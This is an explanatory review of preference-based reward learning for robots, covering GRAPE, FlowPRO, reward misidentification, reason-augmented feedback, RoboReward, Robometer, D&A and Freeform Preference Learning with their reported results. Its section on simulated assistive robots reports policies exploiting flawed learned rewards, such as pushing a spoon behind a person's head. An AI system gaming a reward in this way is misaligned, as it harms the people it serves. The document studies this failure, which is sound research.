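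The method also assumes that the discount factor is known, and long segments need a lot of memory. The experiments used fixed recordings from simulation, so they don't show how well the method would work on a real robot that is collecting new experience.

### GRAPE ranks a robot's attempts by machine

Hejna and colleagues showed that *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method for training language models, is a special case of theirs in which each segment is a single action and both start from the same state. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, extended DPO to whole trajectories of a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Their loss is

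loss = −ln σ( β [ ln π(preferred)/π₀(preferred) − ln π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ] ).

Here σ is the logistic function, and π(preferred) is the product of the probabilities the policy gives to each action in the preferred trajectory. π₀ is the policy before preference training, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the new policy close to π₀. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred trajectory more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under π₀.

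GRAPE ranks trajectories by a computed score instead of asking people to compare them. A *vision-language model* (VLM), which can answer questions about images, divides the task into stages such as grasping an object and moving it. A vision model marks important points in the scene, and a language model writes a cost formula for each stage, for instance to penalise collisions. Each trajectory's score combines these costs, whether the trajectory succeeded, and the probability the policy assigned to its actions. GRAPE then pairs the highest-scoring trajectories with the lowest-scoring ones, retrains the policy on these pairs, and repeats.

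GRAPE therefore avoids training a reward model, but it still depends on a machine-written reward. If a cost formula leaves out something people care about, the preferences will too.

Zhang and colleagues ran 300 trials of 30 tasks on a real robot. GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of them, compared with 39.3% for DPO applied to single steps and 32.3% for the same VLA trained only on demonstrations. In simulation, the success rate was 34.6% when random successes were paired with random failures and 43.1% with the full score, so ranking by the full score added useful information beyond whether the robot had succeeded.

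Changing the costs also changed the robot's behaviour. A version trained for safety reduced collisions on the real robot from 53.3% to 29.8%. A version trained for efficiency took fewer steps but collided slightly more often than the robot trained only on demonstrations.

### Getting matched pairs from a real robot

GRAPE compares attempts that start from the same state. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting such pairs is infeasible in the real world and learns from people's interventions instead. In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way to collect them. When an operator sees the robot making a mistake, the robot moves back to where it was shortly before. A headset shows the operator how the scene looked at that moment, so they can put the objects back. The operator then steers the robot through the correct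 movement. The robot's mistake and the operator's correction form a pair with the same starting point.

DPO is also hard to apply to many newer VLAs because they use *flow matching*, which gradually turns random noise into a short series of movements. DPO needs the probability of those movements, and *CrossVLA* (2026) notes that calculating it for such models is an open problem. Wu and colleagues use the model's prediction error instead. If the new policy reproduces a movement with less error than the old policy does, they treat that movement as having become more likely.

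FlowPRO also deals with the weakness in the 8% and 2% example. DPO can make both movements less likely as long as the rejected one becomes less likely faster, and the robot may then do something unlike either. FlowPRO adds a penalty that grows as the new policy's errors rise above or fall below the old policy's, and it trains the policy to imitate the corrections. On four tasks for a two-armed robot, including plugging in a USB connector, FlowPRO had a higher success rate than four other methods.

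Other work applies preference training to more specific problems in VLAs. *DEFLECT* (2026) aims to help them cope with delays between seeing and acting, and *VISTA* (2026) aims to make their actions depend more closely on what the camera shows.

### What the robot loses without a reward

Training the policy directly avoids errors in a separate reward model and takes less computing, but what the robot learns may be harder to reuse. If someone moves a wall, a reward for reaching the goal is still correct, but the advantage of turning left may not be, because it depends on where the robot can go next. In their follow-up, Knox and colleagues mention this as a reason to learn a true reward, which may work better when the effects of actions change. This benefit requires a reward model that contains actual rewards. If people judge by regret and the program assumes partial return, its "reward model"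 contains advantages, which can go out of date in the same way.

A reward model can also score behaviour that nobody has compared, which lets a robot practise between rounds of labelling. FlowPRO instead needs an operator to watch and correct the robot in each round. GRAPE's objectives are built into the policy, so Zhang and colleagues had to train separate versions for safety and efficiency. Torne and colleagues keep a reward model that scores each criterion separately, so a user can change how much each one counts without retraining the robot.

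## Simulated assistive robots that learned the wrong reward

A reward model can score behaviour that nobody has compared, but those scores can be wrong. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models that predicted new comparisons well, yet policies trained on those models did badly.

Two of the three main tasks simulate caring for a person. In one, a robot arm feeds someone from a spoon, and in the other, it scratches an itch on someone's arm. The third task, Reacher, requires a two-jointed arm to move its fingertip to a target.

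To produce training data, the researchers took an expert policy for each task and replaced none, some or all of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories, ranging from expert to fully random. A synthetic teacher then compared every possible pair correctly, producing 52,326 labels, about as many as PEBBLE used for its sweeping task.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
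|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These failures came from the learned reward, not from reinforcement learning, which did train the policies to earn that reward. On all three tasks, the reward model gave the worse policy a higher total than the better one, with totals of 277 and 124 on the feeding task.

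More comparisons helped on some tasks but not others. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, the success rate for feeding rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, but the rate for scratching reached only 1.3%. On Reacher, the average true reward fell from −13 to −43.

### Two features that always move together

In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from in front of the face, so moving forward also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward moving forward, and the policy trained on that reward pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

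A simplified version shows why more labels of the same kind can't correct this. Suppose the spoon always starts 20 cm in front of the mouth, and the reward is

R = w₁ × gap closed + w₂ × forward movement.

The table gives the score of three clips under three sets of weights (w₁, w₂).

| Clip | Gap closed | Forward movement | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (0.5, 0.5) | Score with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
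| Stops halfway | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stops at the mouth | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Goes 10 cm too far | 10 cm | 30 cm | 10 | 20 | 30 |

If the labelled clips all end at or before the mouth, the two features are equal in every clip. Two clips that differ by d in one feature also differ by d in the other, so their scores differ by (w₁ + w₂) × d. Even a million answers can therefore identify only the sum of the weights. Test comparisons from the same data also lack clips that go past the mouth, so all three sets of weights get the same accuracy. But a policy trained with weights of (0.5, 0.5) gets no reward for stopping at the mouth, and one trained with (0, 1) will keep going.

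A single comparison with the third clip would be more informative. If the person prefers the clip in which the spoon stops at the mouth, training raises w₁ and lowers w₂, because that clip has 10 cm more of the first feature and 10 cm less of the second.

Researchers call this problem *causal confusion*, meaning that the model relies on a feature that accompanies good behaviour but doesn't make it good. Tien and colleagues call the result *reward misidentification*, where the learned reward does well on test comparisons but produces bad behaviour when a policy maximises it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes such failures generally to optimisation, which moves the policy away from the behaviour on which the reward's accuracy was measured. *GIFT* (2026) tries to prevent them by basing the reward on the person's overall intention instead of on correlations in the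 data.

Even a weak correlation in the training data can lead a policy to behave badly. In the Reacher data, the arm moved slightly faster on average in states with a high reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose the weight is 0.1 and speeds in the training data range from 0 to 2. Speed then changes the reward by at most 0.2 and hardly affects test accuracy. But a policy that reaches a speed of 50 earns 5 from speed at every step. The trained arm behaved similarly, folding up and spinning as fast as it could. In the test comparisons, the model had correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but no folded arm in those clips spun this fast.

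### What made the problem worse

Tien and colleagues then removed features that don't affect the true reward, such as the speed of Reacher's joints. This greatly improved the Reacher policy, which did worse the more of these features they left in. Removing irrelevant features didn't help with feeding, because the position of the spoon relative to the mouth is relevant and the model had used it in the wrong way.

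Label errors also made policies worse in ways that test accuracy did not show. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. Even B-Pref's skipping teacher, which had not hurt PEBBLE's performance, led to much worse policies here. This may be because it discards comparisons between two poor attempts, which would have taught the model about bad behaviour.

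The researchers also measured the distance between each learned feeding reward and the true one. A model trained on labels from the stochastic teacher was closer to the true reward than a model trained on perfect labels when measured on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it when measured on the behaviour that the policies produced (0.164 against 0.130).

Missing information had the largest effect on feeding. When the reward model had no data on where the food was, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in 4.0% of attempts. When the reward model had that data, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts in the same set of runs. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0%, even though the policy itself had no data on the food. So a reward model can't learn what people want if it lacks information that matters to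 the task, even though the robot may be able to do the task without sensing it.

Larger reward models improved results on the feeding task with the largest data set but worsened them with the smallest. On Reacher, performance first rose with model size and then fell below that of the smallest model.

The reward for scratching was the hardest to learn because it depends on the tool touching the right spot, moving a minimum distance between contacts and not pressing too hard. More data, a larger model, perfect labels and the removal of irrelevant features all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched. Adding such a feature requires a designer to know in advance what matters, a requirement that learning from comparisons was supposed to remove.

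### Finding comparisons that separate the features

Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new labels during training stops a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds, each time comparing ten new trajectories with one another and with the old ones, but the policies still did badly. They describe the test as preliminary, so a different labelling schedule might work better. They also penalised the policy for straying from the training data, which made it perform worse.

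Another option is to choose comparisons in which the features vary separately. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) designed small grid worlds for this purpose in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In one, a robot carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. If every good attempt goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a sign of success, and the reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

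Chen and colleagues' program picks attempts by information gain and places each one in a single ranking of all the attempts so far, so each placement implies many comparisons. On a task where the robot had to cross a row of lava, the average score was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. Most of the difference came from how many of the five runs settled on the wrong feature. Choosing separate pairs by information gain was often no better than ordinary preference learning. They call their statistical evidence "not particularly strong", and the answers came from a synthetic teacher that made few errors. The program also chooses from a fixed set of recordings, so it can't help if the features always vary together in those recordings.

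### Asking people why

People usually know why they prefer one clip, and their reason can separate features that vary together in the clips. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features mattered and assume that the others did not. They then swap the unmentioned features between the two options and keep the label. In the feeding example, suppose a person prefers the clip where the spoon stops at the mouth to the one where it stops halfway, "because it got closer to the mouth". Swapping the forward movements gives a chosen clip of (20, 10) and a rejected one of (10, 20), so the difference is (10, −10), the same as in the comparison with the spoon that went too far. Swapping features is easy in a table but much harder in video.

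Peng and colleagues measured how much time and effort the explanations took in a study where 36 participants chose between mushrooms. Those who described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only made choices. People who had to compare the mushrooms on every feature did take longer, and found it harder to describe their preferences. With only 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

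In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) had 40 people each judge 20 pairs of videos of a simulated Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, moving past three people towards a goal. Half of the participants could also type a reason, and did so for 61% of their preferences. GPT-4 matched each reason to one of three features: speed, distance to the goal and distance to people. The program then found the part of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest, and raised or lowered the reward there. The resulting policy reached a reward of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 without reasons. But about 12% of the features GPT-4 reported were ones the person hadn't mentioned.

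The robot can also name the features it is unsure about, as in *Asking Smarter Questions*. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people teaching a real Franka arm gave more informative demonstrations after hearing such explanations than they did without guidance.

### Making the reward depend on the reason

A method from March 2026, ReCouPLe, accepts reasons in ordinary sentences and doesn't need a list of features. In Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, a pretrained language model converts a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in a space with many dimensions. A second network learns to place each clip in the same space. The program then splits the clip's reward into a part that lies along the reason's direction and a remainder. The stricter of two versions minimises

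loss = −ln σ(difference along the reason) + λ × (difference in the remainder)²,

where σ is the logistic function and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A further term keeps the first part from absorbing the whole reward.

Suppose the preferred clip scores 0.6 higher along the reason and 1.6 higher on the remainder. An ordinary reward model adds the two differences and gives the person's choice a 90% probability, so further training on this comparison changes it little. ReCouPLe counts only the 0.6, which gives 65%, so training continues to increase that difference, while the penalty shrinks the difference on the remainder.

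Hwang and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in picking and pulling tasks and blue in pushing and placing tasks. They then swapped the colours and measured how often each camera-image-based reward model still favoured the right clip.

| Task | Trained on one task, no reasons | Trained on all four, no reasons | Trained on all four, with reasons |
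|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Pushing | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Placing | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pulling | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

An accuracy of 5.3% means the model almost always relied on colour. Training on all four tasks helped even without reasons, because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. ReCouPLe probably depends on this variety too. If the larger cube had been red in every clip, the network could have placed redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" and still fitted every label. The reason indicates that the same feature mattered in all four tasks, but the network still has to learn from the clips what "larger" looks like.

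The researchers also tested whether the learned reward carries over to a new task. They trained the model on 2,000 comparisons from each of three tasks: pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking and placing it with a wall in the way. On picking and placing without a wall, for which the model had no labels, accuracy was 66.3% with reasons and 54.7% without. Guessing would give 50%, so some knowledge carried over, but even with reasons the model was wrong about a third of the time.

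People may not have to give a reason for every answer. When the model used exact positions instead of images and trained on two tasks, its accuracy at picking after the colour swap was 82.0% with all the reasons and 78.3% with a quarter of them. A model trained on picking alone, without reasons, got 54.0%. However, a program that knew the true reward wrote all the reasons, and no people or physical robots took part. It is therefore unclear how well the method works when reasons are vague, incomplete or mistaken.

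### Reason labels for a navigating robot

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Nayak, Shaik and colleagues tested people's reasons for their preferences on an off-road robot in a two-dimensional simulator. They used 350 human comparisons of paths, with reasons chosen from a list that included "safe clearance" and "smoothness". Choosing from a list should be less work than writing a sentence, but the researchers did not report how long it took.

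Their reward model has a second output that learns to predict the chosen reasons. They also tried a penalty on rewards that are large or change abruptly, which requires nothing more from the person. The robot trained on a mixture of the learned reward and a hand-written one, and three people judged the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced them. These are the results with the larger of two weights on the learned reward:

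| Training of the reward model | Reached the goal safely | Judges preferred its path |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| With the penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| With both | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The judges found reasons much better than comparisons alone, but the penalty without reasons did at least as well. With the smaller weight, combining reasons with the penalty gave the highest success rate, 78.3%, compared with 75.0% for the penalty alone.

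The reasons may have added so little because the design, unlike ReCouPLe, doesn't force the model to base its reward on the reasons it learns to predict. Hwang and colleagues tested a similar add-on, which raised accuracy at picking after the colour swap only from 60 to 62%.

### "Move farther from the stove"

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the person watches one clip and types what should change, such as "move farther from the stove", instead of choosing between two clips.

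The program first learns from pairs of trajectories with sentences that describe how they differ. It represents trajectories and sentences as lists of numbers, so that adding a sentence's numbers to a trajectory's gives the numbers for an imagined trajectory with that change. When a person watches a trajectory and asks for a change, the program trains the reward model as if they had preferred the imagined trajectory to the one they watched. It also assumes that they prefer it to the trajectories other sentences would have given, since they could have asked for any change and chose this one.

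Ten people used both language feedback and plain comparisons with a real WidowX arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without hitting a pan. Each person answered 20 queries of each kind. In a survey afterwards, they scored language feedback 23.9% higher on average. Language queries also took 11.3% less time each, even with the typing, because people watched one clip instead of two. But typing a useful comment takes more thought than picking a clip, and only six of the ten people found language feedback convenient, compared with eight for comparisons.

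Language feedback also requires collecting data in advance. For this one task, the researchers recorded 321 trajectories and paired them with sentences about the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. The method can only handle comments about objects that appeared in this data.

In simulation, learning from comparisons alone led to a failure like the one Tien and colleagues found. The reward model became better at predicting preferences, but the trajectory it ranked highest became worse according to the true reward. Language feedback led to better trajectories with fewer queries. On the real arm, the reward model only had to pick the best of 32 recorded trajectories. No policy was trained on the learned reward, so this test could not show whether a policy would exploit errors in it, as when a robot moves the spoon behind someone's head.

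## Robometer and the use of machine-made comparisons

Hirota and colleagues asked people to type a sentence about every clip they watched. In *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a person writes only one sentence per task, describing the goal, such as getting a cube into a hole. A vision-language model (VLM) then makes all the comparisons, which removes the need for human labels.

The method keeps PEBBLE's training loop but replaces the person with a VLM. As the robot practises, the program stores camera images, draws pairs of them at random, and asks the VLM to describe how well each image meets the goal. It then gives this analysis back to the VLM and asks whether the first image is better, the second is better, or there is no difference. It discards the pairs labelled as no different and fits the reward model to the rest, treating each image as a one-step segment. Asking for the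 label without the analysis gave worse results on three of the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it.

They tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and folding a cloth. On all except cloth folding, it did at least as well as a synthetic teacher that used the hand-written reward. It did better on the sweeping task, perhaps because the hand-written reward gives credit for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do.

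It also beat every method that turned images directly into scores. In one of these, the VLM rated each image from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on these ratings predicted 0 at every step, probably because the VLM had rated most images 0. A comparison can still show which of two nearly closed drawers is further open. The VLM's comparisons were right more often than wrong on every task, though, like people, it made more mistakes when two images showed similar progress.

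But a still image can't show whether a movement was fast or jerky. For the three robot-arm tasks, the researchers also made the arm invisible to help the VLM focus on the object. The VLM therefore judged what the robot had achieved, not how it had moved. It's also unclear whether comparisons are the best kind of feedback to get from a VLM. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) returns to ratings and reports that they make better use of the VLM.

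### One reward model for many tasks

RL-VLM-F has to train a new reward model for each task, whereas a general robot reward model is trained once, on recordings of many robots, and then scores videos of new tasks from a written instruction. Several groups have built such models, and the benchmark *RoboValue* (2026) sorts them by what they predict. Some grade how fully the robot completed the task, while others estimate its progress, the time remaining, or how much further along one moment is than another.

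All of these models need to recognise failure, but most large robot data sets consist of successful demonstrations. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, created examples of failure from successful demonstrations in two ways. One was to pair a video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no progress if it is to clean the pot. The other was to cut the video short while keeping the original instruction. Other AI models wrote the new instructions and checked the labels.

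RoboReward learned from about 45,000 examples to grade the end of an attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The researchers chose grades after a test on three simulated tasks. In that test, policies learned almost as fast from predicted progress as from the true reward, but much more slowly from predictions of success or failure.

Without the altered examples, the average error of the smaller of two RoboReward models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades on a test set that people had checked. The larger model had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models tested, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69.

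The researchers then used the larger model to train a real WidowX arm on two tasks. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts.

| Reward used in training | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM for robotics | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

The person only reported whether each attempt had succeeded, yet the robot learned more from this than from RoboReward's five grades.

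### Ranking failures that nobody can score

*Robometer*, released in March 2026, also learns from recordings of real failures, and it gives a reward for every frame instead of one grade at the end. Successful demonstrations are easy to label, since frame t of T gets a progress label of t/T. The fourth frame of eight, for example, gets 0.5.

No such formula works for failures. Suppose a robot picks up a cup, carries it most of the way to the table, drops it and then pushes it around. Someone would have to decide whether the moment before the drop should score 0.6 or 0.8, and how far the score should fall afterwards. But a successful attempt at the same task is clearly better, so the program can label the pair without scoring the failure.

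The training data contain over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people doing household tasks. The researchers started from a VLM with four billion parameters and trained it to minimise

loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss.

The network receives an instruction and eight frames from each of two videos. The preference loss is −ln of the probability that the network assigns to the better video. The progress loss compares the network's progress estimate for each frame of the first video with the label t/T, and the success loss trains the network to recognise frames in which the task is finished. If the first video shows a failed attempt and has no progress labels, the program omits the progress loss.

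When a robot practises, the network receives only that robot's video, and the reward is the network's progress estimate. The comparisons affect this reward indirectly, because the same network makes all three predictions.

The program creates the comparisons in three ways. First, it pairs a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts that people had already given different progress scores.

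The second way is to pair videos of two different tasks and pick the instruction for one of them. The video that matches the instruction is labelled as preferred, and the other gets a progress label of 0 throughout. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same data set, which makes it harder for the network to choose by recognising the room or the robot.

The third is to pair a stretch of a successful video with a copy that runs partly or wholly backwards. If frames 1 to 6 show a robot setting down a plate, the copy might continue with frames 5, 4 and 3, in which the plate rises again. The progress labels fall as the video rewinds. Robots seldom fail by retracing their own path, so rewound videos can't fully replace recordings of real failures.

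Comparisons also allow the use of recordings with unreliable endings. One data set has 108,118 trajectories from a two-armed mobile robot, but the recordings continue for varying times after the task is done. Labels of t/T would therefore be wrong, so the researchers used this data set only for comparisons.

People had steered robots through the demonstrations and scored some of the attempts, but nobody had to compare any videos. For each data source, the researchers also spent about two minutes watching ten videos and marking where the task really ended.

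### What the comparisons added

The researchers tested Robometer on new videos from six scenes at three universities, which none of the competing models had seen, and on held-back recordings from familiar sources. For successful videos, they measured the correlation between predicted reward and time. Robometer scored 0.95 on the new videos and 0.92 on the familiar sources, compared with 0.88 and 0.77 for the RoboReward model of the same size.

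A program that only counted frames would score a perfect 1 on this measure. *Yuheng* (2026) points out that Robometer's progress labels record elapsed time, and proposes labels based on what the robot has achieved. If a robot spends the first half of a video reaching for a cup, for example, the label t/T would be one half before the robot has touched anything.

A second measure tests how well a model ranks successful, mediocre and failed attempts at the same task. The score is the share of pairs of attempts ordered correctly minus the share ordered incorrectly. Robometer scored 0.66 and RoboReward 0.50, a relative gain of 32%. If there were no ties, these scores mean the models ordered 83% and 75% of pairs correctly. In the version of *Robometer* published in July 2026, the model's score is 0.64, which would make the gain 28%.

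To find out how much the comparisons contributed, the researchers trained the model without some of its parts and tested it on the new videos.

| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts | Gap in final reward between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added, but no recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons and recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

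The correlation with time hardly changed, while the ranking score more than doubled. A model can therefore give steadily rising rewards during successful attempts and still be poor at distinguishing successes from failures, a distinction a robot needs when it learns by trial and error.

Showing the network both videos at once also improved its ranking score, which was 0.64, compared with 0.33 in the same test with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which scores each video separately.

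When trained on RoboReward's data alone, Robometer scored 0.55, so about a third of its advantage over RoboReward came from the training method and the rest from the extra data that the method could use. On RoboReward's own benchmark, Robometer's average error was 0.72 grades, better than the RoboReward model of the same size (0.85) but worse than the larger one (0.67).

### Training robots with the rewards

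The researchers report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative in three kinds of robot learning, each measured over 20 attempts. In the first, a real Franka arm practised tasks, starting from a pretrained vision-language-action model. Its success rate on a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes with Robometer, and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake.

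Robometer's success rate was 1.5 times RoboReward's on the first task and 3.5 times on the second, and the researchers report the average of these ratios, 2.5. Dividing Robometer's average success rate by RoboReward's gives 2.1 instead. The result on the first task is also uncertain, since Robometer succeeded 17 times and RoboReward 11.

In the second test, an SO-101, a small arm that was not in the training data, learned two tasks from a mixture of skilled and clumsy demonstrations. With Robometer's rewards, it succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as it did with the better of two alternatives, RoboReward and a reward given only for finishing the task.

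The third test used Robometer to select useful pieces of old recordings for retraining a policy. The resulting policies succeeded 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best competing method's selections. The other methods included some poor or unrelated recordings, and even small amounts of these made the policies worse.

### Same video, different wording

A reward model that takes instructions as input should give a video the same reward however the task is phrased. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 real robot trajectories and 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions. Rewording alone could change a model's rating of the same video from failure to success. Scores shifted more when the new wording was further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably solved the problem.

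A robot trained with such a reward could learn different behaviour depending on whether its owner wrote "put the cup in the sink" or "the cup should end up in the sink". Jeung and colleagues found that dedicated reward models, trained on robot trajectories, were substantially more stable than general VLMs. This is a reason to train models such as RoboReward and Robometer instead of prompting a VLM.

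The instruction can also bias a VLM towards seeing success. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.3 to reward a robot for unfolding a shirt, but showed the model a video of a robot folding one. The model wrote a short program that rewarded any change between frames, so the robot would have earned reward just for moving.

The D&A method hides the instruction from the VLM while the VLM describes the video. The VLM first lists the objects in the scene, with the instruction available so that it names them in enough detail. In a separate step, it describes what the robot did, given the list but not the instruction. It then reads the instruction again, writes down what success would look like, and scores the description against that.

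D&A needs no training on robot data. On Robometer's test set of new videos, it scored 0.73 for ranking with Gemini 4 Argon and 0.71 with GPT-6 Astra, both higher than Robometer's score. So by November 2026, a well-prompted general model could outperform one trained on a million trajectories. In one of Memmel's own tests, a robot had to press the enter key, and only a small change on the screen showed whether it had. Robometer gave a success and a near miss almost the same reward, while D&A distinguished between them.

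D&A also worked on a real arm that was supposed to put fruit in a bowl but kept grasping an ice cream cone. About 90 minutes of practice with D&A's rewards raised its success rate from 10% to 100%. However, the large models are slow and expensive to run, and a written description can lose details such as exact distances. A high score on ranking also doesn't show that the rewards would stay the same if someone reworded the instruction.

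### What people still need to judge

These machine-made comparisons are about whether the robot completes its task. Robometer is prompted to pick which of two trajectories makes more progress towards it. Suppose one robot sets the table slowly and quietly, and another does it quickly with a lot of clatter. The people in the room may care a great deal about which robot they get, but both succeed, so the program has no basis for ranking them unless people have already scored them differently. Both sets of progress labels rise from 0 to 1, and because t/T measures time as a share of the video, they don't reflect even the difference in speed.

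A user could add a requirement to the instruction, such as setting the table quietly. But the model can reward quietness only if it has learned what that looks like, and the result may depend on the user's wording. Some qualities aren't visible. The Robometer paper notes that the model can't sense contact forces or how secure a grip is, and that it wasn't trained to recognise dangerous states. GRAPE's machine-written cost functions can favour safety or speed, but a person has to choose between them.

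Human labels are therefore still necessary for learning how someone wants a task done, including how much speed they would give up for gentleness, and for checking the models. People verified every example in RoboReward's benchmark, since labels from another VLM alone might contain the same mistakes that the tested model makes.

Labelled outcomes also help when robots fail in unfamiliar ways. Robometer's ranking score on RoboFAC, a collection of 11,000 successes and failures, rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after further training on that collection. But the labels mainly taught it to separate success from failure. Judging the quality of a finished job, such as whether a shirt is neatly folded, requires more detailed labels, which people still provide.

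## Teaching robot arms in 2026: folding, table setting and peeling

In June 2026, Torne and colleagues introduced Freeform Preference Learning (FPL). In FPL, people watch two complete attempts at a task and say which was better on each of several criteria, such as speed, care or the neatness of the last fold. They can also name the criteria themselves, in ordinary words.

### Why one verdict on the toast is ambiguous

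One of the tasks was to move a piece of toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt, the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it might use a spatula but drop the toast. Suppose half of the people asked prefer the first attempt and half prefer the second. An ordinary reward model fits these answers best by giving both attempts the same total reward, so it learns nothing about grippers or dropped toast. A method that filters out label noise might wrongly discard half of the answers as mistakes.

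If people judge hygiene and plating separately, they will probably agree on both. FPL therefore gives each attempt a separate reward, R, for each criterion c, and minimises

loss = −Σ ln σ( R(better attempt | c) − R(worse attempt | c) ),

where σ is the logistic function and the sum runs over every pair and every criterion that someone judged. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the criterion as an extra input. Suppose the model scores the spatula attempt 2 points higher for hygiene and the gripper attempt 2 points higher for plating. It then gives each of the two answers a probability of 88%, and together they add only 0.25 to the loss. With a single reward and evenly split verdicts, the loss can't fall below 0.69 per answer.

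One network computes the rewards for all the criteria on a task. It is a vision-language model with four billion parameters that takes as input a question about the score on a criterion, followed by images from two cameras. Because the criterion is ordinary text, labels such as "speed", "fast" and "efficient" can all help train the same reward. At each sampled moment, the network scores the video up to that point, and the attempt's reward is the sum of these scores. If someone calls two attempts equal on a criterion, the program drops that label.

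### Asking the robot for a high score

The researchers could have averaged the criteria into one reward and used ordinary reinforcement learning. Instead, they trained a *reward-conditioned policy*, which takes the desired scores as part of its instructions. It learns by imitating every recorded attempt, good or bad, with that attempt's scores in the prompt:

loss = −Σ ln π(action | state, score on criterion 1, …, score on criterion K).

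The program first standardises each criterion's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If hygiene scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, an attempt that scores −1 gets −2.0 in its prompt. The policy learns which movements go with good or poor hygiene. When the robot is in use, an operator asks for a high score.

Torne and colleagues built the policy on π0.5, a VLA with publicly available weights. They could repeat the process by having the robot make new attempts, asking people to compare them, and training both models again. On a task that involved folding shorts, people's early comparisons were mostly about whether each fold happened. Once the robot folded reliably, people compared wrinkles and the final alignment.

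### Four tasks on a real arm

In the tests, a Franka arm had to plate toast, fold shorts three times, set a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup, and put a cube into whichever of three bowls the operator chose. The table shows each method's average success rate on each task over about 20 attempts.

| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |
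| Imitating demonstrations and the robot's successes | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, extra labels | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Imitating demonstrations only | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |

FPL beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. That method used no preferences and only added the robot's successful attempts to the demonstrations. A robot trained this way learned to put items in the right places on the table but often dropped the plates.

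The cube task favours FPL because the other methods couldn't be told in a comparable way which bowl to use, and choosing at random would succeed a third of the time. Without this task, FPL still leads by 33 points. The results for single tasks are less certain. On the shorts, FPL beat the next best method by 25 points, but both success rates have standard errors of 10 or 11 points.

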